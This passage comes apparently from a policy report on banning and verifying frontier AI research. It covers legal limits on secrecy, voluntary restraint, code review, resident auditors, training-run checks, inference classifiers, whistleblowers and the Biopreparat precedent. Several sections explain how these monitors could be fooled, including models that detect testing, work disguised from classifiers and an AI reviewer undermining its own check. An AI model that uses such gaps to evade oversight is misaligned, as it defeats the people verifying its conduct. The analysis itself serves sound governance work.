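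Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute. Officials told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a licence for the same text in electronic form. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed.

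After these cases, the government could no longer treat source code merely as equipment. The rulings left open how far it may restrict code because of what the code does, and the Supreme Court has never decided that question. Later courts have mostly sided with regulators, including in cases about exporting nuclear reactor simulation software and distributing files for making guns. Commercial pressure did at least as much as the courts to end the encryption controls, since banks and software companies needed the technology and it was already available abroad. AI methods have similar commercial value and spread faster.

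### What the US Constitution would allow for AI

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025) applies these precedents to proposals to license AI models and to classify AI research. Alex Mark did most of the work as a research fellow, supervised by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute calls the analysis a starting point because the subject lies outside its team's expertise.

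Mark thinks the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but is less likely to protect a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine that nobody reads as an expression of ideas. If he is right, the government has more freedom to restrict a finished model than a paper explaining how to train one. That would make the hospital team's method especially hard to suppress.

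If the government classified AI research and stopped people from publishing it, it would be imposing a prior restraint. Two justices in the Pentagon Papers case would have allowed such a restraint only if disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In the nuclear cases the government could point to what bombs had done. Mark found no comparable demonstration for AI in 2025. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have strengthened the government's position somewhat, but they show that running a capable system can be dangerous, not that one publication would surely lead to disaster.

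Mark therefore recommends avoiding blanket research bans and confining classification to threats that meet the strict test. Article VIII of the draft agreement, which Scher co-wrote, would go much further by forbidding people to publish or teach any banned research. Signing a treaty wouldn't solve the constitutional problem, because American courts put constitutional rights above treaties. A ban on running certain experiments would be easier to defend than a ban on describing them, and a ban on experiments that consist of writing code would fall somewhere in between.

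Mark considers licensing safer. When a licence controls speech, courts generally expect clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and they expect the government to justify any refusal. If a court finds that the safety tests restrict particular content, the government must satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Paradis (2024) takes this position in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*.

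Mark thinks a narrow rule against help with biological weapons could survive even strict scrutiny. He cites a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. The analogy is good for a chatbot that would coach a terrorist, but weaker for a general training method that researchers would publish for everyone.

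Congress would also have to act first. No US agency has general power over AI capabilities, and recent Supreme Court decisions require clear authority from Congress before an agency regulates matters of major economic importance. An earlier president used the Defense Production Act to demand reports from AI developers, but Mark considers it a risky substitute for new legislation because its purpose is to secure supplies for national defence.

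A new agency might then be too slow. Making a significant rule can involve 90 days of White House review, one or two months of public comment and another 90 days of review. Collecting information from companies needs separate approval. Mark puts this at up to 208 days, but the steps he lists add up to 268 with the final review. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they would become more than twice as efficient in 268 days. Mark wants Congress to exempt the agency from most of these steps. This would help the rules keep up, but public comment is the hospital's best chance to explain that a draft rule would cover its scan reader.

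### European and Chinese law

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research shall be free of constraint. Governments may still limit that freedom by law if the limit is necessary and proportionate and preserves the essence of the right. European judges therefore focus more on whether a milder rule would achieve the same aim than on whether a rule restrains speech in advance.

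EU legislation does not restrict most research. The AI Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and generally does not apply to development before a product reaches the market. However, EU export rules cover the transfer of listed technology to people outside the Union, but exempt basic research and information already in the public domain.

A Dutch case tested those exemptions. The government required Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he published his H5N1 influenza paper abroad. He obtained one under protest. In 2013 a court upheld the requirement, partly because it considered the work too practical to be basic research. An appeals court annulled the ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds, so it remains unsettled whether the exemptions cover such work. The hospital team's work is also practical, so under the first court's reasoning the team could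 not count on the exemption if its method were ever listed.

China's constitution also promises freedom of scientific research, but its courts can't strike down a law for violating the constitution. A Chinese researcher who challenged a secrecy rule in court would therefore have much less chance of winning than Bernstein had. The government also requires licences to export technologies in an official catalogue, which has included personalised recommendation algorithms since 2020.

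### Voluntary restraint in AI

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to withhold. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that produced unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then two graduate students had made their own copy, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

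GPT-2 was far weaker than today's models, and the episode is now mainly of historical interest. It is unclear whether the delay prevented harm, since the full release caused little visible harm. But the episode shows that one company can impose only a short delay when others know that a result is possible and have a paper describing the general method. Many leading companies have since stopped publishing their most valuable training methods, largely for commercial reasons.

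Other organisations have tried to make such decisions more systematic. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, published *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper that was not peer reviewed. It covers information hazards, the risks that arise from spreading true information. The lead researcher fills in a first form while drafting the project proposal. If no hazard is likely, the form ends after one answer. A second form follows within eight weeks of the project's start. At the end of the project, the team fills in both forms again and compares the new answers with the earlier ones.

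Reviewers rate the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales and combine the ratings in a five-by-five grid. Low-risk work can proceed without restriction. For riskier work, the team might publish its conclusions but withhold methods or data, and in an extreme case the project could end. Managers and an independent review entity check the researcher's answers. Repeating the assessment is the best feature, because a team like the hospital's would honestly report no hazard at the start. The scores still depend on guesses about what strangers will do.

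In the framework's own example, Al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical publications, and his group built a crude laboratory using methods from leading journals. Open research clearly helped the programme start, but the group never carried out the large-scale attack it planned. A reviewer would therefore have found it hard to judge how much omitting a method would have mattered.

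Conferences could apply similar checks to a whole field. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to add a statement on the wider effects of their work, and the following year it replaced the statement with a checklist. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) want conferences and online repositories to require disclosure and enforce conditions on use. Their main proposal is to give institutions a veto over military transfers and deployment, which deliberately leaves inquiry and publication free. Requiring disclosure at conference submission comes late, since many AI researchers post their papers online first.

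### When publishing helps defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), examine whether publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders. They consider whether attackers would have learned the result anyway and whether attackers could understand and apply it. Publication is more useful to defenders if it brings extra people to the problem, if a solution exists and if the solution can spread quickly.

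Publication often helps defenders in computer security. An attacker may already know about a software flaw, and once researchers report it, the manufacturer can write a fix and send it to millions of machines. Publication may help defenders much less in biology, where a vaccine takes months or years to develop and longer to give to everyone. Some AI misuse, such as forged video, exploits people's trust, which a software update can't change. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers can't simply borrow the norm of disclosure from computer security.

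Their approach is useful because it replaces a general argument about openness with factual questions that reviewers can investigate. The answers can change. If AI systems learn to exploit a newly announced flaw before most users have installed the fix, disclosure will become riskier in computer security too. The hospital team's method is harder to classify, since it is neither a flaw nor a weapon. Publishing it makes every model cheaper to train, including defensive ones, and gives the most help to those who already have many chips.

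### Protecting lawful researchers

Written criteria matter most before anyone enforces a rule. A hospital team could follow a duty to report computing savings above a stated threshold, but not a duty to report everything that might help somebody build superintelligence.

A patent secrecy order lasts for at most a year unless the government renews it, while restricted data has no expiry date. The shorter period suits AI better because, after a year of secrecy, other improvements would have provided much of the hospital team's threefold saving. A renewal should require new evidence that the method is still dangerous and unknown.

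Inventors can appeal against a secrecy order to the Secretary of Commerce, who is part of the same government that imposed it. Researchers who go to court may not be allowed to see the reasons for its decision. When *The Progressive* asked Judge Warren to lift his injunction, he answered in a classified opinion that the defendants weren't allowed to read. An appeal is of little use unless the researcher, or at least a lawyer and an expert with security clearance, can see the reasons.

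Patent law also lets owners claim compensation for losses caused by a secrecy order. An AI rule would have to account for losses other than lost sales, such as the career a doctoral student may lose if she can't publish her thesis. Sahoo and colleagues propose safeguards for their veto that would also suit a publication rule, including thresholds fixed in advance, collective decisions, an appeal and protection from retaliation.

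Independent reviewers would need the expertise to question a security agency's claims. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts but decided it would only add to the many opinions he already had. That was understandable in an urgent case, but a permanent panel could build experience and publish general reasons for its decisions without revealing the methods. It could also look for a milder restriction, such as letting other hospitals use the training method under a confidentiality agreement. The panel would then need a reliable way to limit who received the details, which nobody had for the H5N1 papers.

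## Checking research at declared organisations

A panel that decides which methods to keep secret can judge only the work it hears about, and a research ban has the same weakness. A government that accepts a ban will want evidence that laboratories in other countries are obeying it too. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might provide this evidence, grouped by target.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
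|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Registration of research plans, code review, resident auditors |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of inference |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping algorithms, data and AI systems that can do AI research from spreading |

Five of the 28, including staff training and all three non-proliferation measures, would make violations less likely without revealing any.

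Whistleblowers, interviews and challenge inspections matter most for secret projects. Inspectors can check a declared organisation more directly, because they know where it is and it has to cooperate. Scher would require organisations to declare themselves if their lawful work is close to banned research, or if they have the skill and equipment to do banned research. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify. They would have to stop improving frontier models but could keep running existing ones, so they would still have many chips and engineers. The hospital team, with its small cluster, would probably not have to declare itself.

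### Why research is harder to check than a training run

A training run near the frontier occupies thousands of chips for months, and inspectors can compare its size with a fixed limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its scheme on accounting for chips because they are specialised and take up space, whereas electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months.

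Research can require much less computing. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed fewer than eight H100s, which is less than 0.01% of a data centre with 100,000. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of that centre's computing, the remaining 1% could support 125 experiments at once, each using eight H100s.

A banned experiment may also look like a permitted one. An engineer testing a new optimiser changes some lines of code, trains a small model twice and compares the results, and so does an engineer fixing a fault in a medical model. The banned part may be an idea that fits in a sentence, and an inspector who doesn't understand it won't recognise the experiment that tests it.

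The draft agreement's test is whether a project would "materially advance toward ASI". Both sides can count the operations in a training run, but they cannot measure how far a project would advance toward ASI. Baker and colleagues cover only rules about measurable properties of models, data or code, and they leave how to write such rules as an open problem. A research ban would therefore need a measurable substitute for the test, such as the draft agreement's whitelist of training methods.

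### Plans and records

Under project registration, a declared laboratory would send its research plans to the inspectors before starting work, and they would decide whether a restriction applies. Scher thinks software could do much of the screening, which would make it far quicker than review by the ethics committees that approve medical studies.

Registration mainly prevents accidental violations, but it also stops laboratories from passing off deliberate ones as accidents. If inspectors later find banned work, either they wrongly approved the plan or the laboratory bypassed the register, which is itself a flagrant violation. Like any review of plans, registration would miss unexpected discoveries such as the hospital team's, unless laboratories had to update their entries after surprising results.

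A research plan also shows competitors what a laboratory expects to succeed. If software cleared most plans, inspectors would need to read only the doubtful ones, although those might well be the most valuable.

A less intrusive option is to have the laboratory keep records and hand over selected ones on request. These could include meeting notes, changes to code and logs of computing jobs. Inspectors would compare the records with each other and with the laboratory's products. They would question a new model that was much better than the recorded work could explain. Most records would stay in the building. Scher considers this easier to accept than resident auditors, but weaker as evidence.

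A signed ledger would make the records harder to alter. The laboratory would regularly file a digital fingerprint of its code, a short string calculated from the files. Nobody can reconstruct the code from the fingerprint, but if inspectors later ask for a file, they can use the fingerprint to confirm that the file hasn't changed. They couldn't tell from this whether the laboratory had left out other files.

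Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no banned research is active or planned. The proposal follows the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes the heads of American companies personally certify their financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Signed statements cost little and give honest managers a reason to ask questions, but Scher expects the statements to fail against a highly competent adversary.

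### Automated code review

Scher ranks automated code review first among the 12 mechanisms for declared organisations. An AI system would read all of a laboratory's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. It would tell inspectors only what is relevant to compliance, for example that a file contains a new training algorithm, without showing them the file.

The method has two requirements that nobody has yet shown can be met. Inspectors would have to know that the review took place every time and covered the right code. They would also need an AI reviewer that is skilled enough, that the laboratory can't manipulate and that doesn't undermine the check itself. Baker and colleagues see advantages in an AI reviewer because it can follow up an odd result, unlike a fixed test, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, unlike a human inspector's. Baker and colleagues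 also say it is unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough.

An excellent reviewer could recognise a new optimiser but could only guess at its effect on much larger models. If the ban depends on that effect, a cautious reviewer would have to flag many routine changes to training code.

Scher's list also includes software that records what researchers do on their work devices, and secure rooms where phones are banned. Many companies and government agencies already use such measures to protect secrets. Having outside inspectors oversee them would be new, and researchers in an otherwise open field might leave. Scher puts these controlled work environments last in the group.

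Research on chips should be easier to check than research on algorithms, because a new design has to pass through a few companies before it becomes a product. Designers use software from firms such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, and they need a design kit specific to the factory that will make the chip. Inspectors could work with these firms, and could also take finished chips apart to see whether performance had improved. They might not learn of a design that was never manufactured, but nobody could use such a design to train models.

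### Resident auditors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher suggests similarly placing full-time auditors in selected laboratories. They would see the daily work and could ask why a project had changed direction, so they could judge a suspicious experiment in context. They would also learn many things unrelated to the ban.

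AI companies began voluntary checks of this kind in late 2026, to assess safety risks rather than enforce a ban. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, and a White House accord committed its signatories to working with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has started to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

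OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for evaluators working inside companies. Previously, outside evaluators tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo, which is itself preparing to place evaluators in companies, argues that such tests could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument applies even more strongly to a research ban, since a finished model reveals little about the experiments behind it.

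Auditors also need specific claims to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims and report the results publicly. Under a research ban, a laboratory might have to claim that none of its projects is looking for cheaper ways to train general-purpose models. An auditor could test that claim against budgets, code and conversations with staff, and the laboratory would be accountable if the claim proved false.

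The existing teams are small. METR's team at Anthropic has six members, and a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory. Baker and colleagues counted 1,254 named contributors to Google's Gemini models. Six auditors covering that many people would each have to follow about 200. They could investigate particular claims but could not watch all the research.

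Evaluators may also lack independence. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. A treaty body's auditors would not depend on the laboratory for money, but some would work for a rival government, which most laboratories would find harder to accept.

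### Looking for new methods in training runs

A small secret group might discover a better training method with a few chips, but it would want a large data centre to build a very powerful model. Inspectors who monitor the large data centres can look for the method there. Scher proposes that the operator submit all the code for a training run, and that reviewers check that every algorithm in it is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Software could do most of this checking without showing the code to a person.

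It is easier for reviewers to establish whether a method is already known than whether it is dangerous, because they can compare it with published work. The check would also apply to the hospital team's discovery, even after publication. If a company used the method in a large monitored run, reviewers could pause the run while they decided whether to allow it, whatever the hospital had intended. The check could not prevent anyone from using the method in a secret data centre.

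All this assumes that the submitted code is the code that ran. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check such declarations. Three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. The other three are technical:

- security features built into the AI chips, which would produce signed records of what the chips had done;
- network taps, which would copy a sample of the data passing between chips;
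- sensors on the chips' power supply and other physical signals, combined with a partial repeat of the declared work.

For the partial repeat, inspectors use snapshots of the model that the laboratory saved during training. They choose two consecutive snapshots at random and repeat the training between them with the declared code and data, on chips they trust. If the result closely matches the second snapshot, the declaration is probably accurate for that part of the training. The sensors help to show whether the declared work accounts for all of the data centre's computing.

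Random checks find large deceptions much more easily than small ones. Suppose a laboratory has falsified 1% of the segments of a long run. An inspector who repeats 300 segments has a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one segment in 10,000 is false, the chance is 3%. This weakness is acceptable for a limit on large training runs, because nobody can exceed the limit by a meaningful amount in a single segment. Random checks are much less useful for a research ban, because a single short experiment may be the whole violation.

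None of the three technical approaches is ready for a treaty. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the hardware security of leading companies. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips could cost about $120 billion. The most thorough network taps would require new hardware next to the chips. Power readings give only a rough idea of how much computing was done, because the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1% to around 90%. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get round the technical checks until these checks improve substantially.

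Inspectors could also use power and memory readings to guess what kind of work a chip is doing. Cloud companies already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. The readings might be enough if a treaty banned all new training, since inspectors would only have to distinguish training from inference. Under a narrower ban, they would have to distinguish one small training experiment from another, and the readings might be almost identical.

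### Monitoring what AI systems do

If AI systems come to do most AI research, inspectors will have to watch finished models as well as people. Using a model to design a better training method could be unlawful even if the model is lawful to run. Scher suggests using automated classifiers to flag possible banned research in the model's prompts, tool use and answers.

Many AI companies already run classifiers on their own services to detect prohibited uses, so adding another prohibited subject would be fairly easy. Proving to an outsider that the classifier covers everything would be much harder. Running a model takes relatively few chips, and Scher thinks this kind of monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. Users or models might also disguise the work.

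Scher notes that governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of people. This is true of an AI agent working alone inside a laboratory, but elsewhere customers often write the prompts, and some prompts contain medical records or classified material. Baker and colleagues suggest storing such data for only a few days, keeping a random sample or leaving large customers to store their own. Storage would cost roughly 0.01% as much as running the model, so privacy is the main obstacle.

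A cruder check is for an outside team to test each new model. If a treaty has frozen both computing and research, models should stop improving, so an unexplained gain would suggest that something had changed. Because the testers would need access to the model but not to the laboratory's code or staff, this check suits governments that won't accept closer inspection.

It is hard to tell which gains are unexplained. Nobody can yet predict a model's abilities reliably before training, so testers have no firm baseline. A gain may also come from the company wording its questions to the model better, which the draft agreement would probably allow. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes their scores less informative. Scher concludes that a gain could justify further investigation but could not prove a violation.

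### One thousand false alarms

Any screen that covers a whole field will produce false alarms, and even a very accurate one may produce more false alarms than real ones. The figures in the following example are invented.

If inspectors screen 100,000 research projects and 20 are violations, a screen that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful projects will find 18 violations and flag about 1,000 lawful projects. Fewer than 2% of the flagged projects will be violations, because lawful projects outnumber violations by about 5,000 to one.

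Better software would help only to a limited extent. A screen that wrongly flagged just one lawful project in a thousand would still produce about 100 false alarms alongside 18 correct ones.

A second review changes the result much more. Suppose experts examine every flagged project, confirm 90% of the real violations and wrongly uphold 5% of the false alarms. Inspectors then make site visits to investigate the cases the experts upheld, with the same error rates.

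| Stage | Violations still flagged | Lawful projects still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated screen | 18 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Expert review | 16 | 50 | 24% |
| Investigation on site | 15 | 2 or 3 | 85% |

If each expert review took two days, the second stage would need about nine reviewers for a year. Reviewing all 100,000 projects this way would need about 900 reviewers, so the screen is useful even though most of its alarms are false.

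Each stage also misses some real violations. Inspectors have missed two of the 20 after the first stage and five by the end. The table assumes that the stages make their mistakes independently. If the experts saw only the code that the software had checked, and made the same mistakes for the same reason, they would add much less. They should have different evidence, such as project records or an explanation from the researchers.

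An automated flag should therefore lead to a question rather than stop a project. If every flagged project in the example had to pause for a month, lawful researchers would lose about 1,000 project-months, or more than 80 years of work. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors with ambiguous findings first ask for clarification, then examine the suspicious area more closely, and only then demand more intrusive access. In extreme cases, inspectors could ask for some or all of the organisation's computing clusters to be switched off during the inquiry.

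### Protecting trade and military secrets

The more inspectors see, the more they could pass to a competitor or a foreign government. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as a risk of their own draft agreement. Companies also worry about leaks when they choose their own evaluators. Anthropic won't publish some of what its evaluators learn, such as details of computing and training, because that information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

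In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The published accounts don't show who is right. Either way, a treaty would have to specify what employees may tell inspectors, because careful employees will otherwise tell them very little.

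Governments have solved some of these problems before. Baker reports that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and that states let inspectors, accompanied by representatives of the host country, get close to sensitive equipment. However, a nuclear inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, while an AI inspector who confirms that code contains a banned training method has usually learned the method. Careless inspection could therefore spread the knowledge that the ban is meant to contain.

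The usual proposal is to have software inspect the research and give people only the findings. In the strictest version, inspectors would receive a single yes or no. A laboratory could check how much information leaves the system. This would protect a model's weights well, because they may fill terabytes, but it would protect ideas less well. Baker and colleagues note that a few kilobytes might be enough to reveal an algorithm. Findings about research would therefore have to be very short or drawn from a fixed list.

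Both sides must also trust the machine that does the checking. In one design, a jointly guarded cluster, the inspectors supply and operate the chips, so they know the tests are genuine, while the laboratory's side controls the building and everything that leaves it. Another option is confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Such chips have a poor security record, so relying on them against a hostile state would be risky.

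People would still have to examine the doubtful cases. These inspectors could come from both governments, like those who approve training runs under the draft agreement. Baker and colleagues consider third-party inspectors, whom laboratories might trust more because such inspectors would have less reason to steal secrets. But a third party would take longer to organise and would lack a major power's intelligence services. One compromise is a national inspection office that employs citizens of other countries.

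The most practical arrangement for a research ban seems to be for inspectors approved by both sides to check only the cases that software has flagged. In the invented example, they would see about 1,000 projects instead of 100,000. They would still learn some secrets, and both governments would have to accept this before signing.

### What has been tried

No inspector has yet enforced a ban on AI research, so the evidence comes from other fields and from companies checking their own work.

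| Mechanism | What exists now | What remains on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Project registration | Advance review of medical trials and studies on people | Automated review of AI research plans |
| Code review | Tools that look for bugs and security flaws | Reliable detection of banned research, with proof that all code was covered |
| Resident auditors | Nuclear plant inspectors; voluntary safety evaluators at AI companies | Auditors from a treaty body looking for banned research |
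| Records on request | Access to facility records under the Chemical Weapons Convention | A tamper-evident ledger of a laboratory's code |
| Review of training runs | Limited experiments on verifying training data | Checks on a full-size run at a laboratory that may be cheating |
| Monitoring of inference | Companies' own classifiers for prohibited uses | Proof to outsiders that monitoring is complete |
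| Tests for capability gains | Outside evaluation of individual models | A dependable forecast of what a model should be able to do |

Governments could introduce registration, records and signed statements fairly quickly, because these need rules and staff more than new technology. However, these measures depend heavily on laboratories being honest. The chip-based checks would depend less on honesty, but they need years of engineering and have received little money. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024, and another funder was expected to give $2 million to $10 million in 2025.

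Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, and that all of them grew out of more limited ones. International inspectors at first checked only research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The evaluators now working at AI companies could be a similar start if governments gave them a legal right of access, but at present each company can decide what they see.

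## Detecting undeclared research

Undeclared research is restricted research hidden from inspectors. Auditors and code reviews work only at places the inspectors know about. Scher is mainly worried about secret government projects, which might have their own data centres and excellent security. He also considers rogue academics who continue restricted research out of conviction, but expects them to make slow progress unless they find a new approach to AI. Of the eight mechanisms he lists for detecting covert projects, he puts whistleblowers first and intelligence gathering second.

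### Whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project may come to think that it is dangerous. Article X of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant to make it safe for them to report it. It covers employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, as well as relatives who help them or are at risk. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison these people for reporting a violation, and no confidentiality agreement could prevent them from reporting one. Member countries would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and a safe route out.

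The draft doesn't specify a payment for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues say governments could add one, but that it might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. Their model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that hides a laboratory from inspectors is unlikely to pay a fine, so an AI scheme would need another source of money.

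Article X also protects whistleblowers poorly in the two most important countries, the United States and China. The agreement's technical body must protect their identities, but it must also pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese laboratory through the official channel could therefore have her report sent to Beijing. Removing her name would help little if only 20 people knew about the laboratory. The draft would also protect her if she went straight to Washington, but her own government would probably call that espionage.

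### Interviews and employment records

Under Article IX of the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it. Most would have no violations of their own to report, but they might know that a former colleague had taken a job nobody would discuss. The researcher's own government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An official in the room could stop foreign interviewers from threatening or recruiting the researcher, but would also hear anything the researcher revealed.

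Scher suggests research into better lie detection. The CIA and the National Security Agency already require polygraph tests for all staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. Scher would use a bad result only as a reason to investigate further.

Officials could also monitor where specialists work. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that so few people can advance frontier AI that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. There is a precedent from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. A halt in publishing would reveal less in AI, because leading companies already keep their best methods secret. Barnett adds that tracking would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate.

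The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It would monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. This might expose someone who kept a university post while spending months at a secret site. But it would also involve tracking thousands of people who had broken no law, and some would probably leave the field to avoid it.

A gentler approach is to offer specialists other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs and in touch with colleagues abroad. Scher and colleagues expect that their agreement could leave many AI researchers unemployed, so a similar programme would remove one reason to join a hidden project.

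### How many people would need watching

Scher and colleagues estimated the size of several groups, from a small core of experts to everyone with some technical knowledge of AI.

| Group | Estimate | How they made it |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models add up to 2,708, which they raised to allow for other companies |
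| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An estimate of attendance |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Staff totals for ten companies add up to 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Hugging Face had 8 million users, and 4.8 million students had taken one popular machine-learning course |

These figures are rough. The number of critical people is based largely on one executive's opinion. The hardware total includes all 263,000 Samsung employees, many of whom make phones or household appliances. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of people who matter.

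If each interview took one official a full working day and an official worked 220 days a year, interviewing everybody once a year would take 23 officials for the staff of the leading companies, about 320 for the conference-goers and more than 45,000 for ten million people with basic skills. Governments could easily afford the first two programmes, but these would miss anyone outside those two groups. The hospital team that found a cheaper way to train models, for example, would not be on the staff of a leading AI company. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI, and that intelligence agencies could miss them.

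### Intelligence gathering

Spying needs little preparation, because governments already do it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that human sources, including spies, leaks and interviews, could be in use within a year. Scher also proposes that agencies search financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Published papers could reveal people who break the rules openly, and the IAEA already searches the scientific literature in this way.

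Like several nuclear treaties, Article X forbids members from interfering with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, or deliberately hiding things from them. However, AI research produces few signs that satellites can detect. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed fewer than eight H100s, and eight of these chips draw roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as an electric car charging at home.

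Intelligence on weapons programmes has a mixed record. Information from member states helped the IAEA to identify undeclared plutonium production in North Korea. The agency demanded a special inspection in 1993, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ten years later the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after their intelligence services had wrongly concluded that it had stocks of chemical and biological weapons. An agency that suspects a hidden AI laboratory could also be wrong, and inspectors would be best placed to check if they could get in.

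### Biopreparat

In April 1974 the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation. The Soviet Union had already signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing biological weapons and came into force the following year. Biopreparat grew into a network of research institutes and factories with 30,000 to 40,000 staff. Its scientists made bacteria that resisted many antibiotics, and others that produced substances with unexpected effects on the body. The cover was plausible because making vaccines and antibiotics requires much of the same equipment and expertise as making biological weapons.

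Outsiders got one strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but couldn't demand a visit, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The dispute over the cause lasted until the 1990s.

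Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist who defected to Britain in 1989, revealed Biopreparat's scale. He described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. In 1992 Ken Alibek, the organisation's first deputy director, moved to the United States and confirmed the account. That year President Yeltsin banned offensive biological work in Russia. The programme had by then run for about 18 years, and for the first 15 no insider of Pasechnik's rank had told the West about it.

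Biopreparat is good evidence that whistleblowers are valuable, but it doesn't give much reason to think that large secret programmes are exposed quickly. Most employees probably knew only their own part of the work, and Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad. AI researchers move around much more, and an asylum guarantee might persuade some of them to speak earlier. However, a government setting up a secret laboratory could confiscate its staff's passports, although this might attract notice.

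The Biological Weapons Convention still relies on non-binding confidence-building measures, such as voluntary exchanges of information. A right of inspection might have exposed Biopreparat sooner, but when American and British experts toured several of its sites in January 1991, their hosts denied that the work was offensive and restricted what they could see.

### Who can stop a challenge inspection

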